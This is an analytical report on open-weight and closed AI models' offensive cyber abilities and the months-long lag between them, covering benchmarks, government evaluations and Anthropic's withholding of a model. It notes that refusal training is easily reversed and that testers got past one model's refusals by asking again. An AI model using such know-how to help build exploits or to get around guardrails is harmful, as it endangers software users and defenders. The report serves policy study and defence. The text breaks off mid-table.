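# When open-weight AI models reach frontier cyber capability, and what that means for withholding or guardrailing a model

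## Open weights, guardrails and the cyber abilities at issue

Some AI models can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Developers have withheld some of the strongest such models from the general public and released others with guardrails, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Other developers publish their models as free downloads, and these have trailed the strongest models by some months. This lag limits how long withholding or guardrails can keep an ability from attackers, and how long defenders have to repair their software first.

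### Weights and guardrails

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a fairly short program uses them to turn a request into an answer. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and sells access to the model, so every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it.

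There are good reasons to publish a model's weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a specialised task, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research also needs the weights.

Most guardrails only work while the developer controls access to the model. The developer of a closed model can monitor traffic for signs of abuse, ban accounts and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. It can also run classifiers, which are separate programs that score requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The developer can't rely on any of these measures once the weights are published, because a downloaded copy runs on somebody else's machine and can't be recalled.

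A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards trained into its weights, chiefly refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. But someone who has the weights can train the model further to undo this, and AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse. In AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

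Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, provides a clear example of a guardrail that sits outside the weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations. Anyone who obtained the weights would presumably have a model much closer to Mythos than to Fable.

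### Finding, exploiting and carrying through

"Cyber capability" covers at least three distinct abilities. The first is finding vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker could use. The second is building exploits, which are working attacks that use one or more vulnerabilities. The third is carrying an attack through a network, from the first machine the attacker reaches to the final target.

In early 2026, for example, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, found a batch of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code inside web pages, but was nearly useless at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When the Anthropic team repeated the experiment with its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, the new model produced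 181.

Suppose a thief wants a company's payroll records and knows about one of those flaws. The flaw alone might let the thief crash an employee's browser. If the thief also has an exploit and a way past the browser's other defences, a web page can run the thief's program on the employee's laptop. But the payroll records are probably not on that laptop, so a person or a model still has to collect passwords, find the right server and get into it.

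Attackers can also often skip the search for flaws. Every security fix shows where the old flaw was, and many machines keep running the old version for a while. Carlini and colleagues attribute a large share of real-world harm to "N-days", flaws that are public and fixed but still present on unpatched systems. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and asked it to choose the promising ones to exploit. It chose 40, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. One of the more complicated exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

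Finding flaws still matters to an attacker who wants a "zero-day", a flaw the software's developers don't know about. But finding flaws is comparatively more useful to defenders, who can usually fix a flaw without building an attack on it.

### What the benchmarks measure

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether a model can find vulnerabilities, although the model only has to confirm flaws that somebody has already described. The benchmark uses 1,507 old vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the model gets a written description of the flaw and the code from before the fix, and it has to produce an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. It can pass without building an attack. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor by an overlapping team, adds discovery and repair, using 920 vulnerabilities.

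*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get beyond crashing a program. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and Edge, with V8's normal defences switched on. The benchmark gives the model the fix for each flaw, then tests it for 16 capabilities in five increasingly advanced tiers: reaching the faulty code, triggering the bug, controlling memory inside V8's protective sandbox, reading and writing memory outside it, and running code of the attacker's choosing. Automatic checks grade each capability, so a model can't pass just by claiming success.

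AISI tests the third ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model starts with a foothold and must chain steps into a whole attack. The best known, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they resemble a neglected network more than a well-run one.

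### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The company's central claim was that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of an affected machine, with no human help after the initial request. They also report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked for such exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning.

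Outsiders couldn't check most of this at the time, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which would later prove that it had held the reports in April but not what they contain. The benchmark results are easier to assess. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, gives the CyberGym scores, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an outside result on the ranges. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added results from ExploitBench and from ExploitGym, a larger set of 898 flaws that the models attacked with some standard defences turned off.

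| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced in one try | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, flaws taken to full code execution (main setting) | 0 of 41 | 18 of 41 | Lee and Brumley; Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, intended flaw exploited within two hours | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 | Cheng and colleagues |
| "The Last Ones", average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 | AISI |

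The gap is modest when a task requires only a crash, but very large when it requires an exploit. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The Firefox test, however, left out the browser's process sandbox, which normally confines a compromised web page, and Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the testers removed those bugs. It also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them remotely. It got stuck on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial site. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*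 reports that a newer version of the model later solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. AISI had concluded from the first round that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but it remained unclear whether it could get through a well-defended one.

### Why Anthropic withheld it, and who got access

Anthropic expected models like this to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated bug-hunting tools had. It worried that attackers might benefit more before then if the models were released carelessly. Cheng and colleagues were most concerned that the model could build the pieces of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic also had no safeguards it trusted to block dangerous uses in a general release. The decision was voluntary, and Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the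 company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it.

Selected defenders got the model through a programme described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners were mostly very large companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase, together with security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms were roughly these:

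- Partners could use the model for defensive cybersecurity only, on their own systems and on open-source software.
- Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word).
- Partners would share what they learned as far as they were able, and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days.
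- Anthropic gave a separate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The guardrails on this restricted version were deliberately loose. Anthropic's classifiers covered three categories of use: plainly prohibited work such as writing computer worms, high-risk work such as exploit development, and ordinary dual-use work such as looking for flaws. They flagged these uses but did not block them, because a defender testing a system may have good reason to write an exploit. For general releases of strong cyber models, Anthropic planned to block the first category and, in many or most cases, the second. The restricted version therefore relied on vetting and monitoring instead of refusals, which is the basic idea of a trusted access programme.

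Anthropic then widened access in steps. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, which first had to meet security requirements. The existing partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, Anthropic moved existing members into the top level of a three-tier verification programme that security teams can apply to join. By the time of Mythos 5.2, the starting price had dropped to $8 and $40 per million tokens, and the default terms included 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring.

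### Were the claims overstated?

Sceptics had a reasonable argument. GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released in the same month, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, and no catastrophe followed. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and reaches different verdicts on exploiting vulnerabilities and on finding them.

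It found a clear jump in exploit development. On a single index combining about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Part of the earlier confusion came from testers who had used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview, and part came from tests on which both models scored too close to the maximum to show a difference.

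The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Recorded high-severity and critical vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may explain the increase, but so may the large amount of extra searching that Project Glasswing paid for, since older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The best evidence against a Mythos effect comes from curl, heavily audited data-transfer software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

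A start-up called AISLE went further, saying that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The blogger thezvi responded well to such claims in *Claude Mythos #2*, pointing out that a flaw is much easier to find again once somebody has shown that it is there. A fair test would give both models identical prompts that don't point towards the answer, or would ask the challenger for new flaws of similar severity at a similar cost. AISLE's result is therefore fairly weak evidence about unaided search. The evidence from curl is harder to dismiss, although curl is a single, exceptionally well-examined project.

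Epoch AI came to the view that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved mainly at identifying the serious ones and raising fewer false alarms. At curl it still raised four false alarms to one real flaw, though the maintainers thought that number low. On this view, Anthropic was mostly holding back the ability to build exploits in April, and an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, the later counterpart to Mythos Preview, would have to match that ability.

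## How the lag between closed and open models is measured

Testers measure the lag by giving open-weight and closed models the same tests. They find the earliest closed model that scored as well as the open one, then count the days between the two releases. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the model does about as well on some cyber tests as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. The lag on those tests is therefore 131 days, a little over four months.

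The hard part of measuring the lag is matching an open model to a closed one. Testers have to choose which tests to use, how close two scores must be to count as equal, and which dates to compare. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to about ten months, and much of that spread comes from these choices.

### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's first public comparison of the cyber capabilities of open and closed models covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight cyber model when it came out. AISI gave both models two kinds of test.

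The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, which test particular skills such as web exploitation, cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Of these, 18 need only a technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

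The second was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. For this test, AISI generally averaged ten runs per model and allowed 100 million tokens per run.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Level on the 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Level on "The Last Ones" | Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
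| Cost of one 100-million-token run (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | about $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

AISI's main estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In effect, the new range describes only GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than a closed model seven months older, and that model was itself behind the closed frontier on cyber, so V4-Pro's lag on that test is more than seven months. Because the 2026 figure rests on only two models, the study is decent but not strong evidence that the lag has shrunk.

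On the network attack, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then made no further progress. This doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI gives the result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, although its other ranges produced broadly similar results. But carrying out a whole attack is closer to what a criminal wants to do than solving a single puzzle is, which is a reason not to discount the seven-month figure too heavily.

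AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but the cost of those tokens differed greatly. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs would help little if the model always gets stuck at the same point, but a lot if it occasionally gets past it. A comparison at equal cost would probably show a shorter lag on some tasks. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

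### CAISI's scale and trend lines

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as matching Opus 4.6 on cyber, a lag of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on overall ability, a lag of six months.

CAISI combines different tests with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. It estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task at the same time, choosing the numbers that best fit the whole table of results. The probability that a model solves a task is then

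p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

so only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. On CAISI's charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If a model solves some task 10% of the time, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 53% of the time. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. CAISI ran V4-Pro on only some of the tasks in one benchmark, for example, and estimated the full score from those.

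The overall scale draws on 15 benchmarks and 35 models. A separate cyber scale draws on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive (a collection of 285 difficult hacking puzzles) and two older benchmarks.

CAISI then fits one straight line to US models' scores over time and another to Chinese models' scores. Each line uses only the models that beat every earlier model from the same country, starting with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the difference in ability on a given date. Both distances stay constant if the lines rise at the same rate and grow if the US line is steeper. CAISI also shades the range of straight lines that fit each country's results reasonably well, at 95% confidence.

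These lines compare countries, though, so a closed Chinese model would count towards the Chinese line. That makes little practical difference while the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but AISI's model-by-model comparison measures the open-weight lag more directly.

CAISI tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. A tester who used the public version of a closed model might count refusals as failures, which would make the lag look shorter than it was.

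### Epoch AI's general and cyber indices

Epoch AI's general index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to measure how long open-weight models had taken to reach the same level as closed models since January 2023. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was for a while level with the best closed model.

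In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with a somewhat different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was 4 months.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard for open models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose from 4 months to 6. The rise from 3 to 4 months between the two studies is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the first figure had a wide interval and the method changed.

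The lag is longer on Epoch AI's Cyber index, which Epoch AI built from the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks it had used to assess Mythos Preview. Most of these benchmarks test how well a model constructs exploits. In October 2026, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the index and matched the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

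*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag in general ability. It uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis whose scale stays the same over time. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any model, at 368.

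Raschka also gives the lag on the day each model's weights came out, which was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other 29 days passed after its release, while it remained the best open-weight model. The lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until a better one arrives, then drops. Averages over every day, like Epoch AI's for 2026, are therefore longer than averages over release days. Release-day lags in Raschka's data include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

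### The choice of tests

GLM-5.2 shows how much the tests matter, because so many people have measured it. Besides AISI and CAISI, yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matched it on another Artificial Analysis index. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, compared it with closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes that comparison. Taking release dates from Epoch AI's list of models, the lags are:

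| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Mozilla) | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | at least 61 days |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, 5 March 2026 | 103 days |
| 70 narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| Cyber scale (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 131 days |
| Overall scale (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 187 days |
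| "The Last Ones" (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 204 days |

The same file of weights is two months behind or almost seven, depending on the test.

Part of the explanation is that developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are both public, so CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag on cyber may well be too low.

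The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture, an estimate made within months of the study that found an overall lag of 4 months. An estimate of the lag in general ability is therefore at best a rough guide to the lag in cyber capability.

A single test can give different lags depending on the score chosen as the threshold. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* sets score thresholds and compares when the first closed and first open model crossed each one. In the comments, a reader noted that a DeepSeek V4-Pro score crossed several thresholds at once. Closed models had crossed the higher ones 5 months earlier and the lower ones 8 to 9 months earlier. The person who replied agreed and conceded that some of the thresholds were judgement calls.

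### Saturated tests

A test is no longer useful for measuring the lag once both models score close to the maximum. On one set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench, so the two models are not equally capable.

The lag on such a test depends almost entirely on the matching rule. Measuring from the earliest closed model with a near-perfect score may give a long lag, because that model may be quite old. Epoch AI's rule measures from the last date when closed models were not significantly better, which gives no lag here because they are not significantly better today.

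Cyber tests are also nearing their ceiling. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. This probably had little effect on the July result, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at a level where the tasks could still distinguish between models. It will distort comparisons more as open models approach the ceiling, where they would appear to match Mythos Preview and any stronger model even if they were less capable.

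Testers can bring in harder tests, but then they lose the comparison with older models. In July, AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks because only those allowed a comparison over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* instead divides the history into eras and compares models on the benchmarks that defined the frontier in each. This is a sensible way to describe the history, but it leaves no single scale for tracking the lag.

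### Elicitation and token limits

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort a tester puts into getting good work out of it. This includes choosing the instructions, the settings and the harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, splits up its work and checks its results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

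AISI made no special effort to tune its setup to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with the weights could get better results by spending more time on tuning. Generous elicitation can also overstate an open model's capability. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi noted that all of the model's published benchmark scores came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than similar tests of closed models. He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, compared with Raschka's 95 days.

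Token limits can change scores a great deal. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 tasks to estimate the longest task each model could complete, measured by how long it would take a human. Raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased the estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A comparison between models is therefore valid only if they have the same token limit.

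AISI repeated its narrow tests on all 96 tasks, giving every model the same limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. This is fairly strong evidence that the token limit didn't produce the 4- and 5-month lags. It doesn't cover the network attack, where the lag was longer and a model has to make good use of a very large number of tokens.

### When the clock starts and stops

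The lag can be counted from the date a developer first uses a closed model internally, announces it, or sells it to the public, if it ever does. Raschka counts from the first day a closed model with the same score as the open one was publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached that score earlier in private. This rule would exclude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic didn't put it on general sale. Epoch AI says its general figure may understate the true gap, partly because of unreleased models.

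The right start date for the lag depends on the question. The first internal use shows how long the ability had existed. The date when outside defenders first got access is more useful for measuring their head start. For Mythos Preview, that was around the announcement on 7 April 2026.

The lag should be measured to the date when anyone can download the open model's weights, since that is when the developer loses control of them. The model may launch before then. Moonshot, for example, opened access to Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, so AISI's July study had to leave the model out.

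GLM-5.3's release date is similarly ambiguous. Xu, in *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*, dates the launch to 14 August 2026. Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* was online by 28 August, so the weights appeared no later than that. The model therefore arrived between 129 and 143 days (4.2 to 4.7 months) after the Mythos Preview announcement. Counting from GPT-5.5, which went on sale on 23 April and matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, would shorten both figures by 16 days.

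This is a lag only if GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 7 months is ambiguous on that point. In Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compare "today's" best open-weight model with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months before. If "today" means mid-October, the closed models date from between mid-March and mid-April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. Counting from GLM-5.3's launch instead gives January or February, when Opus 4.6 came out. The first reading fits the newsletter's wording better, but that wording is a one-line summary, and results on individual cyber tests are a better way to determine whether the two models match.

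Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. According to Tom's Hardware, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. For an attacker who will only use their own modest hardware, the lag is therefore longer than the roughly four months Mozilla estimated for the best open models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. Attackers willing to rent hardware don't face this extra lag.

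### Why the difference can grow while the lag stays the same

The capability gap between closed and open models depends on both the lag in months and how fast models improve. If open models trail by L months and the length of task that the best models can manage doubles every D months, closed models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. The study by Lyptus Research found a lag of 5.7 months and a doubling time, since 2024, of 5.7 months, so closed models could handle tasks twice as long.

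The best closed models in that study managed tasks of about three hours, which would put open models at about an hour and a half. After one more doubling, closed models would manage tasks of about six hours and open models about three. The lag would still be 5.7 months, but the difference in task length would have grown from about an hour and a half to three hours.

If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger ratio between the lengths of the tasks that closed and open models can handle. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, using a stricter standard of 80% reliability. At that pace, a 5.7-month lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks 2.3 times as long. Even if open models cut their lag to five months, the ratio would still be slightly above two, so they would have fallen further behind in task length despite the shorter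 lag. thezvi made this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier open models, though "the months are denser now".

Mozilla's estimates are more favourable to open models. Using task lengths from the research non-profit METR, Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months and estimated that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates persisted, both the lag and the ratio would shrink. But Mozilla's estimates come from a fitted trend in general task length, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above its own trend for cyber tasks.

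A jump of that kind barely changes the measured lag at first. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the closed frontier rose sharply, but every open-weight model still matched the same older closed model as the day before. CAISI's scores show the capability gap, which a lag in months doesn't measure. GLM-5.2, released ten weeks after the announcement, captured 21% of the available capabilities on ExploitBench, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. AISI's figure of 4 to 7 months is how long open models took to reach Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and AISI cautioned that it doesn't predict whether they will reproduce the later jump.

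## Which cyber abilities have become openly available

The abilities needed for a cyberattack reached open-weight models at different times. Small open models could recognise serious flaws in a piece of code by April 2026 at the latest. In July, Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated network attack, though only once in ten attempts. The strongest open models couldn't turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit until GLM-5.3 arrived in August.

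### Finding flaws

Within two days of the Mythos Preview announcement, the start-up AISLE had tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on some of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort describes the tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His team isolated the function that contained the flaw, briefly explained what the function does, and asked each model in a single message to look for security problems. The models had no tools and couldn't run code.

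All eight models found the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder to find because that required careful arithmetic. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem and proposed roughly the fix the OpenBSD developers had made. Moonshot's Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but wrongly rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

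AISLE gave the models the relevant code, sometimes with a hint about what to look for. A real search, however, starts from a whole codebase, often hundreds of thousands of files, and Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve there. He argues that a good harness can narrow the search by splitting the code into pieces and asking a cheap model about each one, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant code itself.

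This works only if the model doesn't also flag sound code. After Fort published, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then ran the flawed and repaired versions through most of the models three times each. The models found the real flaw every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b labelled the repaired version safe in all three runs. Qwen3 32B did so twice. Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged it every time.

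Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them have a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags a third of the others would produce about 3,340 warnings. The false-alarm rate is probably much lower on ordinary code than on repaired functions, which look very similar to the flawed ones. But even a 1% rate would mean about 100 false alarms for ten real flaws.

A harness can filter some of these out by requiring the model to produce an input that crashes the program, but people still have a lot of sorting to do. When Wang and colleagues, who built CyberGym, used models to look for new flaws, people checked the 759 resulting crashes and confirmed nine zero-days.

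Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it has also found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE used a range of models for this work, including Anthropic's, so its record is better evidence for the claim about systems than for any claim about open models.

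Evidence on larger open models came in June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) covers security evaluations of GLM-5.2 by two software companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. In Semgrep's, GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39%, against 37% for the rival system. F1 combines precision P, the share of warnings that are real, with recall R, the share of real flaws that the model catches:

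F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If precision and recall were both 39%, about six in ten of the model's warnings would be false, and it would miss about six in ten flaws. Both systems' scores are low, and the two-point difference is too small to rank them.

By August, open models had also caught up on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores of 77.2% for GLM-5.2, 80.0% for Kimi K3 and 84.5% for GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview had scored 83% in April. GLM-5.3's small lead may not mean much, because Z.ai set no time limit.

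The best evidence about finding unknown flaws comes from Anthropic, whose researchers used GLM-5.3 to search real software. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that they found exploitable vulnerabilities in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices. The researchers took part in the search, so the results don't show how well the model works alone, though a skilled attacker would also take part.

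### Kimi K3 and the simulated network

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American government testers examined it together in between. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | not stated as a number |
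| ExploitBench, flaws taken to full code execution | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| "The Last Ones", complete runs | not stated | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at the early stages of building an exploit (32% versus 24%), but it never completed one. An attacker gets little from a half-built exploit, so that failure matters more than the improvement.

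The network result is more worrying. In April, Mythos Preview had completed an average of 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed five fewer steps on average and finished in 1 of 10. It was probably weaker, but the difference in finishes could easily be due to chance. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody had given it a way in. AISI had concluded much the same about Mythos Preview less than four months earlier.

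Kimi K3 could therefore carry an attack through a network without being able to build the kind of exploit that ExploitBench requires. This was possible because the range's designers deliberately put a route through it. Many real companies unintentionally leave openings that are about as useful to an intruder, such as old software and reused passwords.

The evaluation was preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, and the institutes estimated the model's overall cyber level from ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

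### GLM-5.3 and exploit building

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said the model's cyber ability had developed faster than the company expected. Z.ai's own figures show where the model improved. The ExploitGym rows count successes out of 869 tasks, while the version Anthropic used for Mythos Preview had 898.

| Z.ai's figures | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
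| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
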